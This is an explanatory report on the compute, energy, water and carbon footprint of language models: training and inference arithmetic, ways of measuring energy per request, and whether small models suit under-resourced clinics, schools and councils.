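# The compute and energy footprint of AI systems, and small models for under-resourced public institutions

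## What compute, energy and model size mean

The compute and energy footprint of an AI system is the amount of calculation and electricity that goes into building and using it. This varies enormously between systems. A program that recognises a diseased leaf can run on a phone with no connection, while the companies behind the best-known chatbots fill buildings with specialised chips. Development agencies have concluded that if useful AI comes in small models, then village clinics, schools and town councils that could never afford the large ones can use it too. They may well be right, but their conclusion combines several claims about arithmetic, electricity, hardware and staff, and the words people usually use to state it ("small", "compute", "power") each have more than one meaning.

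### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. Its size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth from hundreds of millions of parameters in OpenAI's GPT-2 to hundreds of billions in GPT-3 and close to a trillion in later models.

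Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the tokens so far. To produce an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds of calculation.

Training sets the parameters. Engineers start from random values, run a huge quantity of text through the model, and after each batch adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, with the parameters fixed. The developer pays for training once per version, while whoever runs the model pays for inference at every request. A town council that uses a chatbot normally relies on a model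 that someone else trained.

"Compute" can mean the hardware capacity available for calculation or the amount of calculation itself. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP in print.

### Two rules of thumb

Two approximations cover most of what a reader needs:

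- inference: FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
- training: FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In the simplest design, a dense model, that is all of them.

The 2 comes from the two operations a model performs with each parameter. It multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts this way. Training begins with the same calculation, the forward pass, and then needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the model, and each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per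 parameter per token.

A real model makes the sizes clearer. Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the team trained the first 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the same figure for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same number of tokens. For version 1.5, the Swiss team continued training on roughly 4 trillion more tokens, which added about 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

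Answering a question takes far less compute than training the model. Each token in the question or the answer takes 2 × 8 billion, or 16 billion, FLOP, so a 300-token question with a 500-token answer takes about 13 trillion FLOP.

Both numbers are easier to interpret as running time on a real chip. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the peak, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. At 40 per cent, one H100 would take about 57 years to train the first Apertus 8B and about three hundredths of a second to do the arithmetic for the 800-token request. (Real replies take longer, mostly because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory.) An institution with far too little computing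 power to train a model can therefore still have enough to run one.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever its size. For the first Apertus 8B, that is 45 trillion tokens, or some 56 billion requests like the one above. A popular chatbot can receive that many requests, but no municipal office will send that many.

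In the training formula, compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as model size. *UberWeb* puts Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the figure for the Llama model of the same size. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about 140 times the figure for the first Apertus 8B.

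Both formulas leave out the computation for attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text, but for ordinary lengths the omission is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ with the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a full count, a difference of about 6 per cent. They recommend finer formulas when most of the training uses texts above 100,000 tokens. Long texts also matter when a model is in use. If a planning officer gives Apertus 1.5 an entire case file near its limit of 262,144 tokens, the factor of 2 understates the computation.

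### Active parameters, total parameters and memory

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. Most of their parameters are divided into blocks, and a small routing component chooses a few blocks for each token. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on screening chatbot conversations, reports that one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Another 196 billion are in a lookup module that requires almost no calculation per token.

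| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | FLOP per token | Memory at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 16 GB |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 billion | 140 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, main network | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 16 billion reading, 32 billion writing | about 1,100 GB |

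The DeepSeek model is closer to the 8-billion-parameter model than to the third model in compute per token. But it needs by far the most memory of the three, because the next token could require any of its blocks, so all of them must be quickly accessible. Storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantization) reduces the memory figures in the last column but does not close a gap of that size. Low compute per token matters most to a data centre that spreads the memory over thousands of users, whereas a school with one computer will run out of memory first.

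### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules, so dividing joules by 3,600 gives watt-hours. Ostrovsky uses a 10-watt bulb lit for five minutes as a yardstick, which comes to 10 watts × 300 seconds = 3,000 joules, or 0.83 Wh. A 1,000-watt microwave oven uses the same energy in three seconds because it draws a hundred times the power.

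The distinction between power and energy matters more to a clinic than to most users. Suppose its solar system can deliver 300 watts of power. A workstation that needs 500 watts will not run even for a minute. A laptop that draws 50 watts will run, but over an eight-hour day it uses 400 Wh of energy from the batteries that also run the vaccine refrigerator.

The same number of FLOP can take different amounts of energy, depending on the chip, how busy it is, how much data moves in and out of memory, and whether the measurement includes energy for things like cooling. Compute is therefore a good first guide to energy use, but measuring the energy directly is more reliable.

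### Three meanings of "small"

In the technical literature a small model is one with few parameters. That is a property of the model alone.

A second usage calls a model small if it runs on an ordinary device. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) groups models into rough bands by size. Models with up to 10 billion parameters need 2 to 20 GB of memory and fit on a phone or laptop, those with 10 to 100 billion need a single server, and larger ones need a data centre. These limits shift as devices improve and engineers make models more efficient. From here on, "small model" means a model that runs on one ordinary computer, phone or graphics card, which in 2026 usually limits it to about 30 billion parameters.

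The remaining usage, the World Bank's "small AI", describes an application. The Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) uses the term for affordable, easy-to-use applications that run on everyday devices such as mobile phones. The 2026 report also includes applications that users reach from a basic phone by text or voice call, while a large model does the work in a distant data centre. The Bank's examples include both kinds. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, runs a small model offline on the phone. Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use by text message, runs on a large model in the cloud.

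The wider definition makes sense for a development bank, which cares whether a farmer or pupil gets help and has little reason to care where the computation runs. But it makes evidence about "small AI" easy to misread. If Rori works well, that supports cheap, narrow, well-designed applications, but it isn't evidence about energy use or about whether a model with few parameters could do the same job.

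### Under-resourced public institutions

An under-resourced public institution is a public body that is short of money, dependable electricity or internet, or technical staff. Many are short of all of these, but the shortages differ between institutions, and so does the kind of AI that would suit them.

A rural clinic may have a slow or unreliable internet connection. The World Bank describes clinics that tried an eye-screening tool from Google Health, where uploading an image took more than a minute and one clinic lost its connection for two hours in a day. A tool that works offline would solve that problem. It might not help a rural school with irregular electricity, because a model on a local computer stops when the computer loses power. A municipal office in a small town may have reliable power and broadband, but also a backlog of letters to route to the right departments and no employee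 who could install or repair a model. A model that is smaller to download does little to address that staff shortage.

### The argument for small models as a chain of claims

The case for small models in such places is really five claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Smaller models need less compute.
2. Less compute means less energy and cheaper hardware.
3. Cheaper hardware lets an institution run AI itself.
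4. Running AI itself widens access, for the institution and the people it serves.
5. The loss in capability is acceptable.

The *World Development Report* comes close to making all of these claims. It says small models use far less power than large ones, and notes that an organisation with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can run it on its own hardware, pay no fee per use and keep its data in the country. It acknowledges that small models are less capable, but argues that a model need only be good enough for its task. This position is reasonable, but each claim could be true or false regardless of the others.

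A smaller model uses less compute per token, provided "smaller" refers to active parameters, but it can use more per answer if it writes more text. Apertus 1.5, for example, has an optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. If thinking makes the 8-billion-parameter version write nine times as much text as the 70-billion-parameter version would without it, the small model uses slightly more compute to generate its text.

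Energy use and hardware prices don't always fall together when a model needs less compute. A small model on an old office computer that stays switched on all day to answer a dozen questions may use more electricity per question than a large model on a busy, efficient server. The hardware could still be cheap, because its price depends heavily on how much memory the model needs.

Even if the hardware were free, an institution running AI itself would need someone to choose the model, install it, connect it to the office's documents and notice when it stops working. The World Bank says that whoever deploys a model also takes on its upkeep. People can get access to AI without a local installation or a small model. Ask Viamo Anything, another of the Bank's examples, uses a large cloud model to answer spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so a caller needs no smartphone, internet or local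 computer. Installing a model does not always widen access either, because ministries sometimes install one that nobody uses.

The energy argument and the access argument rely on different claims. Someone who wants to cut electricity use needs the claims about compute and energy to hold, wherever the model runs. Someone who wants more clinics to have AI needs the hardware to be affordable and the clinic to be able to run it, and could accept using more energy per request. The two arguments are often presented as one. The United Nations University's *Small AI, Big Results*, for example, argues that where electricity is scarce, computing takes electricity away from households, clinics and schools. This is a serious point about a national grid, but the paper illustrates it with the electricity needed to train a frontier model, and a clinic choosing between two finished models would not train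 either of them.

Both arguments depend on the claim about capability, which is the hardest to settle in general because what counts as "acceptable" depends on the task. A model that sends one letter in fifty to the wrong department may be a clear improvement for a town hall with a three-week backlog, but a model that misses one in fifty tuberculosis cases needs much closer scrutiny, starting with how many cases the clinic misses now.

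## How the energy of one AI request is measured

Published figures for the energy of one ordinary chatbot reply range from 0.04 Wh to almost 7 Wh. Much of the spread comes from how busy the hardware was and from what each figure counts (its measurement boundary), though models and replies also differ. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two benchmark results for the same model that differ by a factor of six. It is hard to compare a small model on an office computer with a large one in a data centre because their published figures will seldom share a boundary.

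Researchers get figures for the energy of one request in four ways. They read the power sensor in the chip, put a meter on the whole server, add up the energy used by a provider's entire fleet, or calculate the energy from how fast the hardware produces tokens.

### Reading the chip's sensor

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's GPUs have a built-in sensor that reports how much power they draw. Software takes a reading every fraction of a second, multiplies it by the time since the last one, and adds up the results to get the energy used.

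Reading a GPU's power use through software is free, and most researchers use this method or a similar one. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies and found that 117 relied on software readings alone. Only six used an external power meter, and 63 did not name their measuring tool. A GPU reading leaves out the server's main processor, memory and fans, the losses in its power supply, and the building's cooling.

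The sensor also has flaws. *PowerSensor3* (2025) presents an external measuring device and compares its readings with the built-in readings of an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada card. Nvidia's instantaneous reading agreed reasonably well but missed rapid changes, and its older averaged reading was useless for a single short calculation. This is a serious problem for engineers who study bursts of a few milliseconds, but it should matter much less in a benchmark that runs for minutes.

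CodeCarbon, a free tool that many AI researchers use to report emissions, covers the processor and memory as well as the GPU. According to *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025), it reads the GPU's sensor but estimates the other two from fixed coefficients. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) checked it against a wattmeter in two training experiments on a French research cluster. CodeCarbon reported 96 and 80 per cent of the metered energy, while a rival tool, CarbonTracker, reported about 65 per cent both times. CodeCarbon's larger error, a fifth, is tolerable compared with the other discrepancies in this field.

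### Metering the whole server

A meter between the plug and the socket measures all the energy the machine uses. This method is simple and cheap enough for a school or a town council. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) describes a set-up with a standard energy meter, a basic camera pointed at its display and software to read the digits. Basic meters cost less than €10.

In a data centre, operators can get the same information from the server's management system or from the power strip in the rack. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *TokenPowerBench*, a benchmark that records the energy use of the GPUs, processor, memory and whole server on a single clock. They found that GPUs typically account for over 60 per cent of the energy and fans for a few per cent, so measuring only the GPUs can miss more than a third of what the server uses.

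A server meter still leaves out the energy used by building cooling, the network and any spare servers. Whether to count the server's idle power depends on what the measurement is for. *JouleShare* (2026), a method for dividing the energy of a batch among the requests in it, subtracts idle power because the machine would have drawn it whichever requests were running. Subtracting it makes sense when comparing requests on a busy server, but would leave out the main energy use of an office computer that stays on all day to answer a few questions.

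The length of the reply complicates the result too. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a batch into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompts, and a part that grows with every token written:

energy per request = (fixed energy + output tokens × energy per step) ÷ requests in the batch

A longer reply spreads the fixed part of the energy over more tokens, so it can use less energy per token but more in total. Figures per token and per request are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report the length of the reply.

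### Accounting for a provider's whole fleet

Only the company that runs a commercial chatbot can measure it in full. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, did so for the Gemini app in May 2025:

1. They identified every model that helps to serve the app, including those that route and rank requests.
2. They traced these models to particular machines and measured the power at the machines' power supplies.
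3. They included the energy of machines that stood idle in reserve, and multiplied the total by the data centres' power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy of the whole site divided by the energy of its computing equipment.
4. They divided the result by the number of prompts over a day or more.

Google reported that its median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. This is the most complete measurement that any large provider has published, but "median" has an unusual meaning here. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore doesn't show how energy use differs between short and long prompts to that model.

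The figure covers only the Gemini app and excludes training, data storage, networks outside the data centre and the user's device. Partha Ranganathan, a Google vice president, told reporters that adding products such as the AI answers in Google Search would mix "apples and oranges", according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*.

### Estimating from speed

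Outsiders who cannot measure a commercial service can calculate what a similar one would use. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, did this at Microsoft with open-weight models, and the journal *Joule* published the final version in 2026. Their formula is, in effect:

energy (Wh) = PUE × server power (W) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3,600

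For example, a server with eight H100 chips running Llama 3.1 405B can draw up to 10,200 watts, and averages about 70 per cent of that, or 7,140 watts, when busy. In one benchmark on the team's list, the server produces 3,662 tokens per second across all the requests it is handling. A 300-token reply therefore accounts for 0.082 seconds of server time and uses 585 joules, or 0.16 Wh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives a total of about 0.20 Wh.

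The speed is the weakest part of this estimate. In another benchmark on the same list, the same model ran at only 2,050 tokens per second with the same number format and text lengths, which would raise the estimate to 0.35 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues allowed for this kind of uncertainty by simulating 10,000 queries with varying reply lengths, server power and PUE. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, ordinary queries with a 500-token prompt and a median reply of 300 tokens used a median of 0.31 Wh, and the middle half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used a median of 3.91 Wh, and the middle half used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The long-query estimate is probably low, because the team assumed that servers maintain their speed throughout very long replies. The medians from an earlier version of the paper, 0.34 and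 4.32 Wh, still circulate.

OpenAI's best-known figure is also about 0.34 Wh, but the match is a coincidence. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses this much energy. He did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the figure or what it covers, so readers cannot tell whether it includes idle machines or cooling, or whether "average" means the mean or the median.

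In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment, which traces impacts back through manufacturing and supply. It gives the carbon emissions and water use for a 400-token reply from Mistral's chatbot, but the summary in Elsworth and colleagues has no energy figure. The energy can't be calculated from the carbon figure, because the result depends on the electricity grid and an unknown share of the carbon came from making the hardware. If all 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide came from electricity, the reply would have used about 3 Wh on the average American grid and about 28 Wh on the French one.

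The most recent estimate, published by Ostrovsky of the research group Epoch AI in July 2026, is that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh. That is double Epoch's 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh for a query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the new figure also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Including that share is reasonable for estimating the AI industry's energy use, but less so for a clinic choosing between finished models.

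| Figure from | Date | Per request | What it counts | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | chips, host machines, idle reserve, building overhead | median text prompt in the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | not stated | "average" ChatGPT query |
| Mistral | July 2025 | 1.14 g CO₂e, 45 mL water | life cycle | 400-token reply |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 0.31 Wh | busy server, building overhead | median reply of 300 tokens, large open-weight models |
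| Microsoft | 2026 | 3.91 Wh | busy server, building overhead | median reply of 5,000 tokens, same models |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | running the model, plus a share of its development | 100-word message to a free chatbot |

### One request at a time, or many

Public benchmarks test open-weight models on standard hardware, so other people can repeat the measurements. The two best known are AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY. AI Energy Score, from the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, uses the CodeCarbon tool to measure mainly GPU energy and converts the result into a star rating for buyers. It sends requests one at a time to keep models comparable. ML.ENERGY also measures GPU energy, but it keeps the server busy with many simultaneous requests, as a commercial service would.

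Batching has a large effect on the energy measured per query. In the comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B uses about 1.01 Wh per query in AI Energy Score, after they adjusted that figure for the number format, and 0.04 Wh in ML.ENERGY. Batching could easily explain most of this 25-fold difference, but it may not explain all of it, since one figure is an average over 1,000 queries and the other a median, and the replies may differ in length.

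To write one token, the hardware has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter, that is 70 GB for this model. An Nvidia H200 chip's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, so even if the chip could hold the model and did nothing else, it could write at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user. When many users share the chip, each pass through memory produces one token for each user. In the speed tests that Oviedo and colleagues collected, eight H100s, which have slower memory than the H200, together produced about 14,600 tokens per second with this model, or about 1,800 per chip. That is more than 25 times the single-user limit. A busy chip draws more power than one that is waiting for its memory, but far less than 25 times as much, so sharing the chip reduces the energy used per token.

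Niu and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 32 requests to 1,024 cut energy per token by a factor of two to three across the models they tested, with the steepest fall up to 256. Specialised serving software used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than a basic research library. Lengthening prompts from about 2,000 tokens to 10,000 roughly tripled the energy per output token of Llama 3 70B.

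Both ways of testing are valid, but their results aren't directly comparable. ML.ENERGY's conditions resemble those of a cloud provider with thousands of simultaneous users, while AI Energy Score's are much closer to those of a single clerk running a model on an office computer. Comparing a small model's AI Energy Score result with Google's 0.24 Wh will make the small model look worse than it is, because AI Energy Score tests a chip without batching requests, while Google's figure comes from a fleet that batches them.

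### From chip energy to the full figure

Google's breakdown makes it possible to correct for the boundary, at least roughly. For the median Gemini prompt:

- The AI chips use 0.14 Wh.
- The processors and memory of the host machines add 0.06 Wh, for a total of 0.20 Wh.
- Idle machines in reserve add 0.02 Wh, for a total of 0.22 Wh.
- Cooling and other building overhead add 0.02 Wh, for a total of 0.24 Wh. (Google's average PUE is 1.09, and 0.22 × 1.09 = 0.24.)

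The full figure is about 1.7 times the chip figure. Google also published a narrower estimate of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the chips in its most efficient data centres. Vahdat and Dean (2025) call this estimate "an optimistic scenario at best" in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*.

The ratio helps to reconcile other figures. For Llama 3.1 405B, ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh at the GPUs, while Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.39 Wh for the server and building. Multiplying the first by 1.7 gives 0.36 Wh, and most of the disagreement is gone. ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B was the only production-style measurement to fall outside the middle half of the Microsoft estimates, which for that model runs from 0.05 to 0.17 Wh. The same correction brings it to 0.07 Wh, comfortably inside. (The Microsoft per-query figures leave out idle reserve, so a ratio nearer 1.6 would be fairer, but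 the result hardly changes.)

The ratio is less certain outside Google. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30 per cent for the host machine and using a PUE of 1.2, which gives a ratio of 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the chip energy. Ostrovsky writes that chips receive less than half the power in an AI data centre, which would put the ratio above two. All of these estimates assume fairly busy machines. On a server that is idle most of the day, the energy per request could be many times what the chip uses while it answers.

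### Why the older estimates were higher

For several years, the most quoted figure for a ChatGPT query was about 3 Wh. Alex de Vries calculated it in a 2023 paper from the published specifications of Nvidia's older A100 chips, a model size of 175 billion parameters and assumptions about the length of a typical exchange. Oviedo and colleagues point out that this estimate and some later ones did not allow for batching or specialised serving software, and they conclude that estimates of this kind are 4 to 20 times too high for large commercial services. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that an ordinary query to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 2.25 Wh, compared with Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.63 Wh. The EcoLogits calculator gives 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a reply of only 50 tokens.

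That criticism is convincing against anyone who uses 3 Wh for an ordinary query today, but it is less clear that de Vries was badly wrong in 2023. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of better models, which would put the median prompt at about 8 Wh in May 2024. Part of that fall could come from Google's odd definition of the median, under which the value can jump when a different model starts to serve the middle prompt, but the 3 Wh figure still seems outdated rather than absurd.

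It is also close to the 3.91 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for a long reasoning query, although for different reasons. An office whose staff mostly use reasoning modes would badly underestimate its electricity use if it assumed 0.3 Wh per question.

### The typical request and the average request

Most of the best-known figures describe a typical request. To calculate its total energy use, an institution needs the mean, which is much higher because a few requests use far more energy than the rest.

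The Microsoft paper gives a median of 0.31 Wh per query, but its estimate for a billion ordinary queries is 0.73 GWh, or a mean of 0.73 Wh each. One reason for the gap is that the total, unlike the median, includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, networking and spare servers. Without that factor, the mean is still about 0.56 Wh. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the total for a billion queries rises to 1.7 GWh.

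Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, examined AI electricity use at Australian universities. They simulated six kinds of request to a frontier-type model and got a median of 0.297 Wh but a mean of 0.797 Wh. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh and deep problem solving 5.46 Wh, and the most energy-intensive tenth of requests used 58 per cent of the electricity. The exact numbers depend on their illustrative mix of tasks, but any mix with a minority of long reasoning tasks would give a mean well above the median.

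The paper then models a university with 20,000 students, whose users send about 17 million messages a year. Multiplying the number of messages by the median energy per request gives about 5 MWh. The full model gives 17.3 MWh, more than three times as much, partly because some messages trigger further calls to the AI model in the background. In the paper's 2030 scenario, which assumes heavier use of AI agents, each visible message leads to an average of 2.2 calls, and the same multiplication gives a total about 15 times too low.

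Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, argues for measuring energy per completed task instead of per prompt. This measure would also suit small models, because a model that uses a fifth of the energy per reply saves less than it seems to if the user has to ask three times.

### Water and carbon

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh corresponds to 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Google calculates the water use by multiplying the computing equipment's energy use by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average amount of water its data centres consume for cooling.

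The dispute is about whether to count the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Google's estimate of five drops for the median Gemini prompt leaves it out. Pengfei Li and colleagues included it when they estimated that GPT-3 used 10 to 50 mL per reply, and Mistral's figure of 45 mL covers the model's life cycle. Elsworth and colleagues compare Google's five drops directly with these figures and call the difference "orders of magnitude". The comparison is unfair because the estimates count different things, but leaving out power-station water explains only a small part of the gap. Even if power stations consumed 4 litres per kWh, the median Gemini prompt would need only about 1 mL more, for a total of roughly 1.2 mL. Most of the remaining difference must come from other things, such as older and less efficient models, longer replies or the rest of the life cycle. None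 of these averages shows whether a particular data centre takes its water from a river basin that is short of it.

The accounting method also has a large effect on the carbon figure. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt, of which about 0.01 grams comes mainly from making the hardware. For the electricity, it uses a market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh, which credits the company for the clean energy it buys. The location-based factor, which reflects the grids its data centres draw on, was 345 grams per kWh. Using that factor would triple the total to about 0.09 grams.

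Both methods are standard, and a company that pays for new wind farms can reasonably want credit for them. But Garland and Heneghan caution that buying renewable energy certificates does not necessarily reduce emissions on the grid. The location-based figure is safer for comparing a cloud service with a machine in the office, since the office will normally have to use whatever electricity the local grid supplies. Using 0.24 Wh of electricity causes about 0.01 grams of emissions in France and 0.16 grams in India, based on the national averages Garland and Heneghan list.

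### What the developers do not disclose

When Garland and Heneghan checked their model in November 2026, the industry figures available for comparison were still the 0.24, 0.34 and 0.31 Wh in the table above. Only Google's is a documented measurement of a commercial product. Microsoft's is an estimate based on other companies' open-weight models, and OpenAI gave no method for its figure. None covers Anthropic's Claude.

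Even Google does not publish the length of its prompts and replies, the hardware that processes them or the mix of models. It also does not give the mean, which a customer would need to work out a total. Its figure does not cover the models released in the year and a half since, and it gives no separate values for reasoning modes, agents, images or video.

Garland and Heneghan propose that providers state, at a minimum, what counts as one request, how many tokens go in and out, whether the figure is a mean or a median, the model and type of hardware, how busy the machines were, the measurement boundary, and the place and period any carbon figure is based on. They would also like providers to state how many model calls each kind of user query involves. Developers already have most of this information, because they need it to plan capacity and set prices.

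Customers can get some information about their own use. Google Cloud's carbon reports cover the paid Gemini service for software developers, so an organisation that builds its own application on it can see the emissions for its account, but not per user or query. Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software does not include the Copilot assistant. A ministry that uses AI mainly in Word and Outlook therefore has no figure from its supplier and has to rely on estimates like the ones above.

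## Training, hardware and total electricity demand

Per-request figures such as Google's 0.24 Wh leave out the energy used to train the model, run earlier experiments and manufacture the chips. Most of that energy use happens before customers have access to the model, so each request's share depends on how many requests the model later serves.

### Training and development

The most detailed public estimate for a recent frontier model comes from Epoch AI. It covers Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch's researchers started from xAI's public statements and concluded that training took about 246 million hours of H100 time. They converted this to electricity in four steps:

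1. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so an hour at full power takes 0.7 kWh.
2. Other equipment in the servers and network roughly doubles this (a factor of 2.03).
3. Cooling and power conversion add 20 per cent.
4. During training, the hardware averages about three quarters of its peak power.

The result is just under 1.3 kWh per chip-hour and about 310 GWh in total. That total would supply about 30,000 American homes for a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of 10,500 kWh a year for an average household. xAI's statements are vague, so the number of chip-hours could be far off. *How much energy does AI actually consume?* (Clark, 2025) gives over 50 GWh for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

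Small models take far less electricity to train. Training the first Apertus 8B took the equivalent of 500,000 hours on one H100 chip, or about 57 years. With Epoch's allowances for other equipment and cooling, that comes to 0.64 GWh, roughly 1/500 of the figure for Grok 4. The Swiss team's actual consumption will differ somewhat, depending on its chips and building.

Before the final training run, companies test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research spending on compute went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its rival MiniMax. The MiniMax figure relies on a rough estimate for one family of video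 models, and without it the share falls to about 12 per cent.

If energy use were proportional to spending, and xAI resembled these companies, developing Grok 4 would have taken between 1.4 and 3.2 TWh. That is probably too high, because a chip idle between experiments costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power, and because some of the research will also benefit later models. Still, a total several times the energy of the final training run is more plausible than a total equal to it.

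A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip many of the experiments, which would help a national project with a small budget. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

### Spreading training over a model's lifetime

The calculation is a simple division:

training energy per request = training energy ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

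If Grok 4 stays in service for two years and answers a billion requests a day, the 310 GWh used to train it comes to 0.42 Wh per request. At a million requests a day, it comes to 425 Wh per request.

| Requests per day, for two years | Grok 4 (310 GWh) | 8-billion-parameter model (0.64 GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.42 Wh | 0.0009 Wh |
| 100 million | 4.2 Wh | 0.009 Wh |
| 1 million | 425 Wh | 0.88 Wh |
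| 10,000 | 42,000 Wh | 88 Wh |

These figures cover final runs only, so experiments could multiply them several times over.

Training uses about as much energy as answering requests when a model has hundreds of millions of users, but it accounts for nearly all of a little-used model's footprint, even if the model is small. For an 8-billion-parameter national model that answers 10,000 requests a day, training adds 88 Wh per request, more than 300 times the 0.24 Wh that Google's median prompt uses. The model would have to answer about 2.7 billion requests, or roughly 300 for every resident of Switzerland, to bring training's share down to 0.24 Wh per request.

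A country may have good reasons to train its own model, such as a language that existing models handle badly, but doing so will save energy only if a great many people use the result. Publishing the parameters helps because it spreads the energy used in training over other people's requests too. Building on an existing model also helps. The extra training for Apertus 1.5 8B took about a quarter as much compute as the original run.

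A town council choosing among existing models can ignore the energy used in training, but a ministry that commissions a new model should count the energy used by the whole training run.

### Making the hardware, and cooling it

Chip manufacture, like training, produces emissions up front that are then spread across users, but there is much less evidence about their size. Google attributes 0.01 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt mainly to hardware, which is a third of its published total but only about a ninth of the location-based total. Hardware accounts for a larger share of emissions when the electricity is cleaner. A machine that answers a dozen questions a day also spreads its manufacturing emissions over far fewer requests than one in a busy data centre.

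Mistral's study of its Large 2 model is the best life-cycle study available. According to a summary by the software developer Simon Willison, the total after 18 months of use was 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. Antimony equivalent measures the depletion of minerals by converting each one into an amount of antimony, a scarce metal. A 400-token reply accounts for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent.

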